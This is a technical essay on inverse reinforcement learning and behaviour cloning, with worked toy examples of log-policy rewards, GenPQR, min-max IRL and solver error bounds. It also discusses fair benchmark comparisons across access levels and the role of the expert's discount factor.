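The solver works backwards. With α = 1, the soft value V of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its soft Q-values. The café is worth log(7 + 1) = log 8 and the empty room log(1 + 1) = log 2. The doors themselves pay nothing, so these are also the soft Q-values of the two doors:

π(left) = 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and π(right) = 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2

In the café, the expert eats with probability 7/8.

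This calculation used the transitions and a value for α as well as the reward. With α = 0.5, the expert goes left 96% of the time under the same reward. An ordinary solver, which ignores the entropy bonus, goes left every time.

### From a policy to a reward

We can turn action predictions into a reward by setting r(s, a) = log π(a | s). The reward is then log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the left door and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the right door. The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, and a softmax over the two rewards returns 0.8 and 0.2.

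It is less obvious that this works when actions have consequences, because the expert also cares about what comes later. The proof takes a few lines. With α = 1, the soft Q-value has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ exp Q(s′, b)], summing over all actions b

When r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the soft Bellman equation is solved by Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). The sum in the future term becomes Σ π(b | s′) = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the equation reduces to Q(s, a) = r(s, a), which holds because both sides equal log π(a | s). If rewards are bounded and either γ is below 1 or the horizon is finite, this is the only solution. Taking the softmax of Q then gives back π.

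For other values of α, the reward is α log π. With this reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so looking ahead never changes the choice of action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic. The formula doesn't use transition probabilities or a discount factor, so anyone with a cloned policy can apply it.

The proof doesn't carry over unchanged to a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose Q* takes a maximum over the next actions instead of a soft sum. Subtracting the largest log-probability in each state repairs it, because the best action then has a reward of zero everywhere:

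r(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(a | s) / max π(b | s)]

Neither version works for an expert who never takes some action, because log 0 is minus infinity. In practice, programmers set a minimum probability. A minimum of 0.01 gives an unused action a reward of −4.6, while a minimum of 0.001 gives it −6.9, and the demonstrations don't determine which minimum is better.

### What the log-policy reward is good for

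For an expert with α = 1, the log-policy reward is related to the true reward r by

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the soft value under the true reward. The added terms are potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Shaping leaves the ranking of policies alone, so the log-policy reward ranks policies correctly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* derives two results from this. First, without a tie-breaking rule, IRL only has to find some reward that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the soft model, and behaviour cloning already provides one, log π. Second, for any two policies and any starting state, the difference in expected return is the same under log π as under the true reward, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

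In the café example, going left and eating has a return of log 0.8 + log 0.875 = −0.36 under the log-policy reward. Going right and sitting has a return of log 0.2 + log 0.5 = −2.30. The difference is 1.95, which is exactly the reward for eating.

These returns leave out the entropy bonus, so a user can give an ordinary solver log π as the reward and may get a better policy than the clone. In the six-cell corridor with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert in cell 4 takes the exit only about 7% of the time, so a clone that always picks its most probable action would turn back. Under the log-policy reward, exiting from cell 4 returns −2.65, while staying inside forever returns −4.65. The difference of 2 again equals the true difference, and the solver's policy takes the exit.

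By the same reasoning, cloning methods can be included in tests of reward distance. Shaping doesn't change STARC distance, so if a clone matches this kind of expert exactly, the logarithm of its action probabilities is a reward with a STARC distance of zero from the true reward in the original environment.

### When the door leads elsewhere

Now suppose someone swaps the café and the empty room. The expert would take the right door 80% of the time. The log-policy reward is still −0.22 for the left door and −1.61 for the right, and every state still has a soft value of zero, so the converted model goes left 80% of the time and reaches the café in only 20% of episodes. An ordinary solver does worse with this reward. Going left and sitting returns −0.92, while going right and eating returns −1.74, so the solver always goes to the empty room.

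The left door's −0.22 includes the value of the café that used to be behind it. Ordinary potential shaping would still work after the swap, because the term γΦ(s′) depends on the state the agent reaches. The log-policy reward depends only on s and a, so it still includes the values of the old destinations.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, calls a reward "disentangled" from a set of transition rules if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. *f-IRL* (2020) includes a theorem that a reward disentangled from all transition rules must depend on the state alone. Unless a policy is uniform, its logarithm differs between actions in the same state, so it fails this condition.

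Restricting the learner to state rewards doesn't always solve the problem, though. The theorem can only hold if the true reward depends on the state alone, since any true reward is trivially disentangled from everything. In the café example, the expert's reward depends on an action. A state reward would be the same for eating and leaving, so it would predict that the expert eats half the time.

### Recovering the reward itself

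To get from log π to a reward that survives the swap, the user has to supply something the behaviour doesn't reveal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* asks for a normalisation of the form

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), for every state s

Here μ is a chosen set of weights over the actions and g is a chosen number for each state. In the simplest case, one action, such as doing nothing, has a known reward of zero. Economists have long used this version, for instance in a model of when to replace bus engines. Given a normalisation, the paper's method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward or GenPQR, has three steps:

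1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take the logarithm û(s, a) of its probabilities.
2. Estimate the Q-value that satisfies Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b)]. Start with Q = 0, compute the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fit a regression to the results, and repeat.
3. Return the reward r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 evaluates a fixed policy, μ, and contains no maximum, so GenPQR doesn't have to solve the MDP. It does require the discount factor and the next state of every recorded step.

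Suppose the user knows that leaving either room is worth zero, and so is opening the right door. For the left door, step 2 adds log 0.8 to the café's log-probability of leaving, log 0.125, which gives −2.30. For the right door, it gives log 0.2 + log 0.5, also −2.30. Step 3 subtracts one from the other and gives zero, so the doors are worth the same and the preference for the left door came entirely from the café.

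| State | Action | True reward | Probability | Log-policy reward | GenPQR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Left door | 0 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Hall | Right door | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Café | Eat | 1.95 | 0.875 | −0.13 | 1.95 |
| Café | Leave | 0 | 0.125 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Empty room | Sit | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Empty room | Leave | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |

If the user chooses a different normalisation and assumes that the rewards in each state average zero, the method returns 0.97 for eating, −0.97 for leaving the café, and 0.49 and −0.49 for the two doors. After the swap, this reward predicts that the expert goes left 64% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. More recordings from the original building would not reveal the mistake, because the reward already reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly.

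The behavioural model has a similar limit. Any policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward, so a good fit isn't evidence that the expert chooses soft-optimally. If the expert doesn't, GenPQR still returns a well-defined reward, but it might not be what the expert wants.

The paper tests GenPQR in a simulation with continuous states, five actions and γ = 0.9. In this simulation, the expert really is soft-optimal and doing nothing really has a reward of zero. The results below come from 1,000 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, averaged over 100 runs. DeepPQR is an earlier method that also relies on a do-nothing action.

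| Method | Squared error of the reward | Correlation with the true reward | Log-loss of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR on a cloned policy, neural regression | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1.546 |
| GenPQR on AIRL's policy, neural regression | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.608 |
| DeepPQR on AIRL's policy | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.608 |
| GenPQR on a cloned policy, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 | 1.546 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.624 |
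| AIRL's own state reward | 2.17 | −0.01 | 1.608 |
| Logarithm of AIRL's policy | 3.40 | 0.37 | 1.608 |

Four of the rows start from the same AIRL policy, so an action-prediction test gives them the same log-loss, but their reward errors range from 0.63 to 3.40. The choice of regression also matters, since GenPQR with boosted trees did worse than DeepPQR.

The table is weaker evidence against the methods in the bottom rows than it looks. Squared error penalizes shaping, so the log-policy reward's error of 3.40 doesn't show that it would rank policies badly in the same environment. The maximum-entropy entry uses a learned Q-value as if it were a reward, so it is a weak representative of its family. The state reward was unlikely to do well in a simulation where the true reward depends on the action.

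GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grows when the do-nothing action is rare, because DeepPQR learns a key quantity only from the transitions in which the expert took that action. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In another experiment, with 20 actions, GenPQR also used a separate dataset of states and noisy rewards, without actions, to estimate g. With 5,000 such trajectories, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 without them. This improvement depends on reward data, which most reward-learning methods don't have.

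The method is sensitive to errors in the estimated log-policy. In the paper's error bound, their effect on the reward grows like 1/(1−γ). These errors are also largest for actions the expert rarely takes, so the reward is hard to recover accurately from a nearly deterministic expert.

### One estimation problem or two?

The logarithm converts a finished policy. A separate line of work asks whether the two kinds of training are already solving the same problem.

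*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) made an early attempt at an answer with f-MAX, a framework that describes each method by the divergence it minimises between expert and learner. Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. AIRL minimises a KL divergence between their distributions of state-action pairs, so it also trains the learner to visit the states the expert visits. Its KL divergence puts the learner's distribution first, the reverse of the order in cloning. GAIL uses the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) independently derived cloning and GAIL from a similar framework.

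AIRL therefore differs from cloning in two ways: it matches states, and it reverses the direction of the divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues separated the two effects with a variant, FAIRL, that matches states but puts the expert first in the divergence, as cloning does. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the cloner's return was −62, AIRL's was 8,043 and FAIRL's was 7,924. The pattern was the same on the other three robots. The researchers concluded that state matching explains most of AIRL's advantage over cloning.

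The experiment makes the direction of the divergence an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of state matching from that of access to the simulator. A learner has to act to find out which states it visits, and the cloner never acted during training. The cloning baseline also looks unreliable, because its return on the Walker robot fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32, and each figure averages only three runs.

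Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour establish a tighter link, for a family they call min-max IRL, which includes maximum-causal-entropy IRL. It solves

min over r, max over π: J(π; r) + αH(π) − (average return of the demonstrations under r)

where J(π; r) is the expected return of π under r and H(π) is the expected total entropy of its choices. The inner step finds the policy that beats the demonstrations by the most, and the outer step picks the reward that makes this margin smallest.

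If the candidate rewards are α log π for policies π in some class, this IRL problem is equivalent to behaviour cloning with log-loss over the same class. The equivalence holds for any finite dataset, whether or not the transitions are random. Behaviour cloning with log-loss is therefore a form of IRL with an unusual set of candidate rewards.

For an ordinary class of rewards, such as weighted sums of features, the counterpart of min-max IRL is maximum likelihood over the policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. To see how close the two are, write V for the soft value under a candidate reward r and π_r for its soft-optimal policy. In a finite-horizon task without discounting, adding up α log π_r(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s) along a recorded trajectory gives

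−α Σ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ δₜ

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ]

The left side is α times the log-loss. The first two terms on the right are the min-max loss for a fixed starting state. The correction δₜ measures how much better or worse the next state was than expected. It averages to zero over the population of trajectories, so the two methods have the same solutions with unlimited data. If the transitions are deterministic, δₜ is zero at every step, and the two methods also agree on finite data.

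With random transitions and few recordings, the correction can matter a lot. Suppose a single lever replaces the two doors and opens onto the café or the empty room with equal chance. In ten recordings, the expert lands in the café seven times and eats in six of them, and the only unknown is the reward for eating. Maximum likelihood uses the choices made in the café to estimate that the expert eats 6/7 of the time there, and sets the reward to log 6, or 1.79. Min-max IRL instead tries to find a reward under which the soft-optimal policy eats 0.6 meals per episode. The expert averaged that many only by landing in the café more often than expected, and no policy can average more than 0.5, so the estimate rises to whatever limit the programmer has set.

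With random transitions, the maximum likelihood loss need not be convex in the reward, so gradient descent can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example in which two rewards have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, and the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. The min-max loss is always convex. It is still an open question whether any IRL algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally practical under random transitions.

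### How fast the error shrinks

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights learned by min-max IRL shrinks at a rate of order 1/n in the number n of demonstrations. So does the trajectory KL in excess of the lowest that the reward class allows. Earlier guarantees for IRL were of order 1/√n. At the 1/n rate, cutting either error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times as many needed at the 1/√n rate.

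The theorem assumes a finite horizon, bounded features and weights, a positive entropy bonus, independent demonstrations and a minimum number of them. Every change in the weights must also change behaviour, which rules out features that only add shaping. The theorem also assumes that the MDP is solved exactly, so any errors from the solver are additional. The expert need not fit the model, but if it doesn't, the error stops shrinking at the level of the best fit that the reward class allows.

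With deterministic transitions and an expert who fits the model, the trajectory KL is of order d/n. Behaviour cloning reaches the same order in Hellinger distance, up to logarithmic factors, when the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in d features, apart from the normalising term. Neither learning rule is inherently faster in that setting, because the result depends on whether the expert is simpler to describe by a reward or by a policy. A reward is simpler for a driver who follows the quickest route, since the list of turns is complicated, while a policy is simpler for an animal that always turns towards the light. A comparison that gives one model the right features and the other a generic network therefore mostly tests the features.

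IRL still has one advantage from knowing the transitions. If the reward used for testing belongs to the class the learner searched, min-max IRL bounds the performance gap directly, much as feature matching does. This bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate of order 1/√n, and includes an extra term for the entropy bonus.

### Text generation as a deterministic case

Language models are the most widely used systems that come close to the deterministic case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition rule, which is known and deterministic, appends the token to the text. For example, from "The color of the sky", the action "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is".

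When a language model writes an answer, the prompt is the only random part of the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood loss then equals the min-max loss computed on the recorded prompts instead of the full distribution of prompts. Training a model to predict the tokens of example answers is behaviour cloning, so it is also min-max IRL, and the trained model contains a reward of α log π for each token.

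Adding up this reward over an answer gives

α log π(answer | prompt) = total reward of the answer − V(prompt)

If the model gives one answer to a prompt a probability of 0.08 and another 0.02, the first answer's total reward is higher by α log 4. This assumes the people who wrote the examples chose their words soft-optimally. Rewards for answers to different prompts can't be compared this way, because V(prompt) is unknown and varies by prompt.

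The swapped-doors problem can't arise in plain text generation, because appending a token always has the same result. It returns when the model works with a search engine or talks to a user, because the next state then includes text that the model didn't write. The replies are also random, so the correction term is needed again. If someone replaces the search engine, a query that used to lead to a good page may lead to a bad one, but the log-policy reward for that query will still be high.

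## How should a test treat a model that needs an MDP solver or access to the environment?

In the café example, a solver had to combine the expert's reward with the building's layout to produce behaviour, whereas the cloned policy could act immediately. Researchers often say that reward learners "need a solver", but the phrase covers several requirements, and not every method has all of them.

Feature matching calls a solver in every round of training, whereas SCIRL needs one only at the end, to turn its reward into behaviour. In both cases, the solver needs information about which states actions lead to, and that information can also help a method that never infers a reward.

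Solving for a policy at test time can itself give a reward learner an advantage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned rewards in several environments with different dynamics. The experimenters used the learned reward to optimise a new policy for each environment, but kept the same behaviour-cloning policy throughout. This is a sensible way to test whether a reward transfers, though the reward learner's policy benefits from information about each test environment that the cloner never gets.

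### Access levels

The access level is what a method may use besides demonstrations. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) explains the main levels with a car on a track. Offline, the learner has only recordings of the expert's laps, which is enough for behaviour cloning. Online, the car also drives laps, and training reduces the difference between its laps and the expert's, as in GAIL. In the interactive setting, the expert also looks at images from the car's laps and says what they would have done. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, refits the policy and repeats.

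It also matters whether recordings include steps by someone other than the expert, which show what other actions do, and whether a simulator allows restarts from any state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that traditional reward learners can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with episode length. Restarting the learner from states the expert visited reduces this to a polynomial number per round, although errors may then compound quadratically. The paper's practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these restarts with ordinary ones. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such restarts are impractical when it is hard to put a robot into a chosen state. A test should therefore list them separately from ordinary access to the environment.

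| Access besides expert demonstrations | Methods that can work with it |
|---|---|
| None | Behaviour cloning; GenPQR; SCIRL with a heuristic |
| Recorded steps from other policies | Relative entropy IRL; SCIRL |
| Environment or simulator with ordinary starts | GAIL; AIRL |
| Simulator with restarts from chosen states | FILTER |
| Full transition model | Feature matching and maximum-entropy IRL in their basic forms |
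| Environment and answers from the expert | DAgger |

The last two rows have no natural order, because a transition model contains no information about the expert's preferences and the expert's answers contain none about where untried actions lead.

### What extra access can buy

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how some of these levels of access affect performance when there are |S| states, episodes of H steps and N expert episodes. With demonstrations alone, behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert has a performance gap of at most order |S|H²/N, and no algorithm has a better worst case. Letting the learner query the expert during N episodes of its own doesn't improve that worst case.

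Knowing the transition probabilities helps a learner match the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert in some states that appear in the recordings. In the remaining states, it uses the transition model to choose actions that match the expert's recorded statistics as closely as possible. For a deterministic expert, its gap is of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the episode length and N is the number of recorded episodes. For episodes of 100 steps, that is a tenth of behavioral cloning's |S|H^2/N, ignoring constants. MIMIC-MD doesn't infer a reward, so when a reward learner with a transition model beats a cloner without one, the transition model alone might explain the result.

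Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, give a more general account. They treat imitation as a game in which a discriminator looks for some function whose average differs between expert and learner, and the learner tries to remove the difference. These averages are called moments. The game depends on what the discriminator can observe:

| What the learner matches | Access | Worst-case performance gap |
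|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | Environment | order εH |
| Q-values in the expert's states | Demonstrations only | order εH² |
| The expert's Q-values in its own states | Environment and expert queries | order εHc |

Here ε is the error that remains in the game, averaged over time steps, and c is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Behaviour cloning belongs in the middle row.

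An example with a cliff shows where the extra factor of H comes from. Suppose an episode has H = 100 steps, and a wrong action on the first step sends the learner over the edge, so that it loses 1 on that step and every later one. A learner that falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert loses 10 on average. In the expert's states, its only error is on the first step, so its average error is 0.1/100 = 0.001. A discriminator that is given the learner's own trajectories also counts the steps at the bottom of the cliff, which the learner reaches in a tenth of episodes, so the measured average error is 0.1. To reduce this measured error to 0.001, the learner has to fall only once in a thousand episodes, for an average loss of 0.1.

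But the same ε is harder to reach in some games than in others. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions and 20 steps, a reward matcher may have to search 2²⁰ trajectories, or about a million. Matching Q-values in given states involves only 40 options, two at each step. The better guarantee therefore assumes that the solver has solved a problem that may be far harder.

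Later work narrows the advantage of access. Foster and colleagues' Hellinger bound implies that a log-loss cloner's gap grows at most linearly with H, even when every step can give a reward. This holds when the expert is deterministic and the candidate policies include the expert's and use the same rule at every time step. Without further assumptions, expert queries can't improve on this. The bound is consistent with the quadratic limit of Rajaraman and colleagues, who allow a different rule at each step, so the amount to learn also grows with H. It is also consistent with the cliff example, because Swamy and colleagues start from a given matching error and Foster and colleagues from a number of demonstrations. When Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes of a simulated walking robot, the cloner's gap as a share of the possible reward stayed about the same.

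But expert queries can make a large difference when the model is too small to represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an algorithm, OVI, that only has to represent the expert's Q-values, which can be much simpler than the policy. The paper also proves that if the learner is only assumed to be able to represent those Q-values, the amount of expert data an offline method needs must in general depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. In the experiments, the expert was a network of width 64. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods had ten rounds of queries. OVI beat cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The size of the networks can therefore change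 how much a comparison depends on access.

### When the solver makes the mistake

A poor return can be caused by the solver instead of the reward, and even a small solver error can matter a lot. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that watching the policy often doesn't reveal whether the solver or the reward is responsible.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider a solver whose estimate of every state's optimal value is within ε of the truth. If the policy always takes the action that looks best by these estimates, its loss in any state is at most

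2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, so an error of a thousandth of that maximum could lower the policy's value by about a fifth of the maximum.

A task with two states shows how the loss builds up. Moving from A to B and staying in B both give a reward of 0, while staying in A gives −0.198 per step. The true optimal value of both states is 0, but the solver estimates 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Staying in A then appears to be worth −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, and moving to B appears to be worth 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099. The two actions tie, so the policy may stay in A forever and lose 0.198/(1 − 0.99) = 19.8. This loss equals the bound exactly. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describe the bound as probably loose, which seems right for most tasks.

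Singh and Yee extend the bound to rewards that are wrong by up to α per step:

(2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ)

If α is also 0.1, the bound rises to 39.8. A small loss doesn't guarantee success. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 on the fiftieth step, a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.006.

Solver errors during training can also distort the learned reward. Feature matching adjusts the reward weights by comparing the expert with the solver's latest policy. If the solver has missed a better policy for the current weights, the next update changes the weights to compensate for the solver's error.

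*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) improved the solver inside maximum-entropy IRL by adding expert transitions to the solver's memory and using expert actions in its value estimates. Training reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 times faster on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and 18 times faster on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. If a test stopped training after a fixed number of steps, the same reward-learning method could look good or bad depending on the solver.

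A useful control is to run the same solver, with the same budget, on the true reward. If the resulting policy also falls short, the solver is at least partly responsible. In small MDPs, experimenters can plan exactly instead. The discount factor is another solver input. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found that a discount factor below the expert's own often gives better results faster.

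### Replacing the inner solver with a classifier

SCIRL avoids solver errors during training because it has no inner solver. Klein and colleagues use the same kind of reward as feature matching, R(s) = θ·φ(s). The expert's Q-values then have the same weights:

Q(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. An optimal expert picks the action with the highest θ·μ(s, a), and a linear classifier chooses a label in just this way. The algorithm has three steps:

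1. Estimate μ(s, a) for every recorded state and every action.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the expert's action, with μ(s, a) as the description of action a.
3. Use the classifier's weights θ to return the reward θ·φ(s).

The first step evaluates only the expert's policy, which is much easier than repeatedly searching for the best one. But it requires information about actions the expert didn't take. A simulator can provide this if the expert, or a program that acts like the expert, can take over after each trial action. Trying each of five actions ten times from each of 400 recorded states would take 20,000 simulated runs.

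When only expert recordings are available, Klein and colleagues estimate μ for the expert's action from the rest of the recording. For every other action, they multiply that estimate by γ, as if a wrong action merely delayed the expert by one step. The expert's action then outscores the others by (1 − γ)θ·μ, so the classifier chooses it wherever θ·μ is positive. The classifier can learn that the expert's future is good, but not what particular mistakes lead to. They acknowledge that their theoretical analysis doesn't cover this heuristic.

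That analysis guarantees that the expert is close to optimal under the learned reward if the classifier and the estimates of μ are accurate. It doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the learned reward does well under the true reward.

Klein and colleagues tested the heuristic version of SCIRL on a simulated three-lane motorway, with 9 to 400 recorded steps. They compared it with a version of feature matching that ran for 70 rounds and used the exact transition model. Once it had about 100 recorded steps, SCIRL performed about as well as feature matching, and it ran roughly 100 times faster. It also did better with around ten steps than an ordinary classifier did with 400.

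SCIRL's result against feature matching is impressive because SCIRL had less information during training. Its result against the classifier is harder to interpret because, to score SCIRL, the experimenters computed the best policy for its reward. That requires knowing how the traffic and the car move, while the classifier had only the recordings. The experimenters also averaged performance equally over all states, including those the expert rarely visited, where knowing the dynamics probably helps most.

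### Computing time as a result

Economists have their own methods for inferring rewards from choices, called dynamic discrete choice models, which attribute apparently inferior choices to random influences that the researcher can't observe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that one such method, the nested fixed point algorithm, is equivalent to maximum-causal-entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods solve the MDP again each time they update the reward.

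The conditional choice probability method (CCP) estimates the expert's policy from the recordings, evaluates that policy once, and uses the result in place of the optimal soft values. The nested pseudo-likelihood method (NPL) repeats this a few times with improved policies. These methods do different amounts of solving, but all of them still use the transition probabilities, so they need the same access to the dynamics.

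Sanghvi and colleagues measured log-loss, the EPIC distance between rewards and two kinds of performance gap, together with training time in seconds:

| Task | Exact solving | NPL | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, 16 by 16 grid | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 64 by 64 grid | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

With plenty of demonstrations, all the methods performed about equally well, but on the largest grid exact solving took three hours and CCP took under two minutes. With few demonstrations, exact solving was clearly better in a grid with obstacles, where three informative features let the learner generalise from a few states to many. In MountainCar and Objectworld, every method did poorly with little data. Exact solving was therefore worth the extra computing time only when demonstrations were scarce and the features were good. A table of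 final scores from a test with plenty of data would have shown a tie without showing the difference in computing time.

### One solver for every method

Experimenters who can't solve the task exactly often give every method the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, "to ensure a fair comparison". They tested their own reward learner and several other methods on four simulated robots, with one expert trajectory per robot.

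This convention prevents a reward learner from winning simply because it has a newer solver, but it leaves several other sources of unfairness. Behaviour cloning doesn't use a solver, so sharing one makes no difference to it. On Hopper, the cloner scored 21, GAIL 2,758 and the new reward learner 3,263, against the expert's 3,593. Zhang and colleagues attribute the cloner's failure to the small amount of data, but the other methods had the same trajectory and could also train in the simulator. The comparison shows that one demonstration plus a simulator beats one demonstration alone, but it doesn't show how much the inferred reward contributed.

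Zhang and colleagues also didn't hold the number of environment steps equal. They trained the methods "until they converge" and report no step counts, so one method may have needed many times more steps than another. Each score averages three random seeds. Some scores for IQ-Learn, a competing method, come from its original paper rather than the shared setup, but the text and the results table disagree about which ones.

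### Equal access, or full access at a stated price

The best argument for equal access is that it lets an experimenter tell why one method scored higher. If both methods have the same recordings, transitions and knowledge of the test environment, the difference has to come from their learning rules or the assumptions built into them.

Restricting both methods to demonstrations can be unfair to the reward learner. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) observes that reward learners designed around trial runs keep their drawbacks when they have to work offline, so a poor score might mean only that the method was outside its intended setting. Giving both methods a simulator is also awkward, because a behaviour cloner can't use it. The test should compare the reward learner with a method that can use the simulator or model without inferring a reward, such as MIMIC-MD.

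Matching the budget is often easier than matching every kind of access. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) gave learning with and without interaction the same 4,000 simulated episodes and also reported training times. Interaction led to lower costs in every configuration of the expert, and the difference can't be due to the number of episodes.

The case for full access is practical. A company with a good driving simulator wants to know which method makes the best use of it, and has little reason to care which would win without it. Restricting one method's access just to match the others would mislead this company. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls a comparison with rival algorithms unfair because they need an extra approximation step, which makes them slower and less accurate. But if that step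 is unavoidable, its effect on speed and accuracy matters to someone choosing a method, so the comparison should include it.

Full access is only informative if the experimenters report how many demonstrations, environment steps, restarts and expert queries each method used, and how much computing time. On Hopper, the method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) earned about the same returns as the best rivals. But it needed roughly 60,000 environment steps to reach its best performance, compared with 210,000 for a recent adversarial method, and comparing returns alone would have missed this difference.

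These resources have no common unit. A thousand simulated steps may cost almost nothing, while a thousand steps on a real robot can take hours and break parts, and an expert's answers may be more expensive than either. Any single score that combines them depends on prices that vary between users.

Equal access seems better for testing a claim that inferring rewards is a better way to learn, and it must cover the final call to the solver. For a claim about which method to use in a given setting, it is better to allow full access and itemise the resources each method uses. If resources allow, an experimenter can run the same reward learner at two access levels, for instance SCIRL with expert recordings alone and then with extra transitions, to measure how much the extra access helps that method.

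## What changes when a model must be told the expert's discount factor?

Most reward learners also need the expert's discount factor γ, which demonstrations don't contain. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 2. The delayed reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, so the expert waits.

Suppose an expert passes up an immediate reward of 1 to receive a reward R five steps later. A behaviour cloner can learn to wait without being told the expert's discount factor γ, because the recorded action already reflects it. A reward learner has to infer R, and the choice shows only that R × γ⁵ ≥ 1. If the learner assumes γ = 0.9, it infers that R is at least 1.69. With γ = 0.8 the minimum is 3.05, and with γ = 0.5 it is 32.

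When the delay becomes six steps, a learner that assumed a γ of 0.8 and chose the minimum reward of 3.05 values waiting at 3.05 × 0.8⁶, or 0.8, so it predicts the immediate choice. The expert still waits, because it values waiting at 2 × 0.9⁶, or 1.06. Part of the mistake comes from choosing the minimum, though. With the true γ, the minimum of 1.69 would be worth only 0.9 after six steps, so the prediction would still be wrong.

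More recordings separate the two causes. If they show that the expert waits six steps for the large reward but not seven, a learner with γ = 0.9 places R between 1.88 and 2.09, and a learner with γ = 0.8 places it between 3.81 and 4.77. Both reproduce every recorded choice. Now suppose the expert chooses between two small rewards, 1 now and 1 on the next step, and the large reward after two steps. The expert compares 1.9 with 1.62 and takes the two small rewards. The learner with γ = 0.9 predicts this for any R in its range. The learner with γ = 0.8 compares 1.8 with at least 2.44 and predicts waiting. Correcting γ afterwards doesn't repair the reward. With R = 3.81 and γ = 0.9, the model predicts that the expert would wait up to twelve steps in the original choice, twice as long as the expert does.

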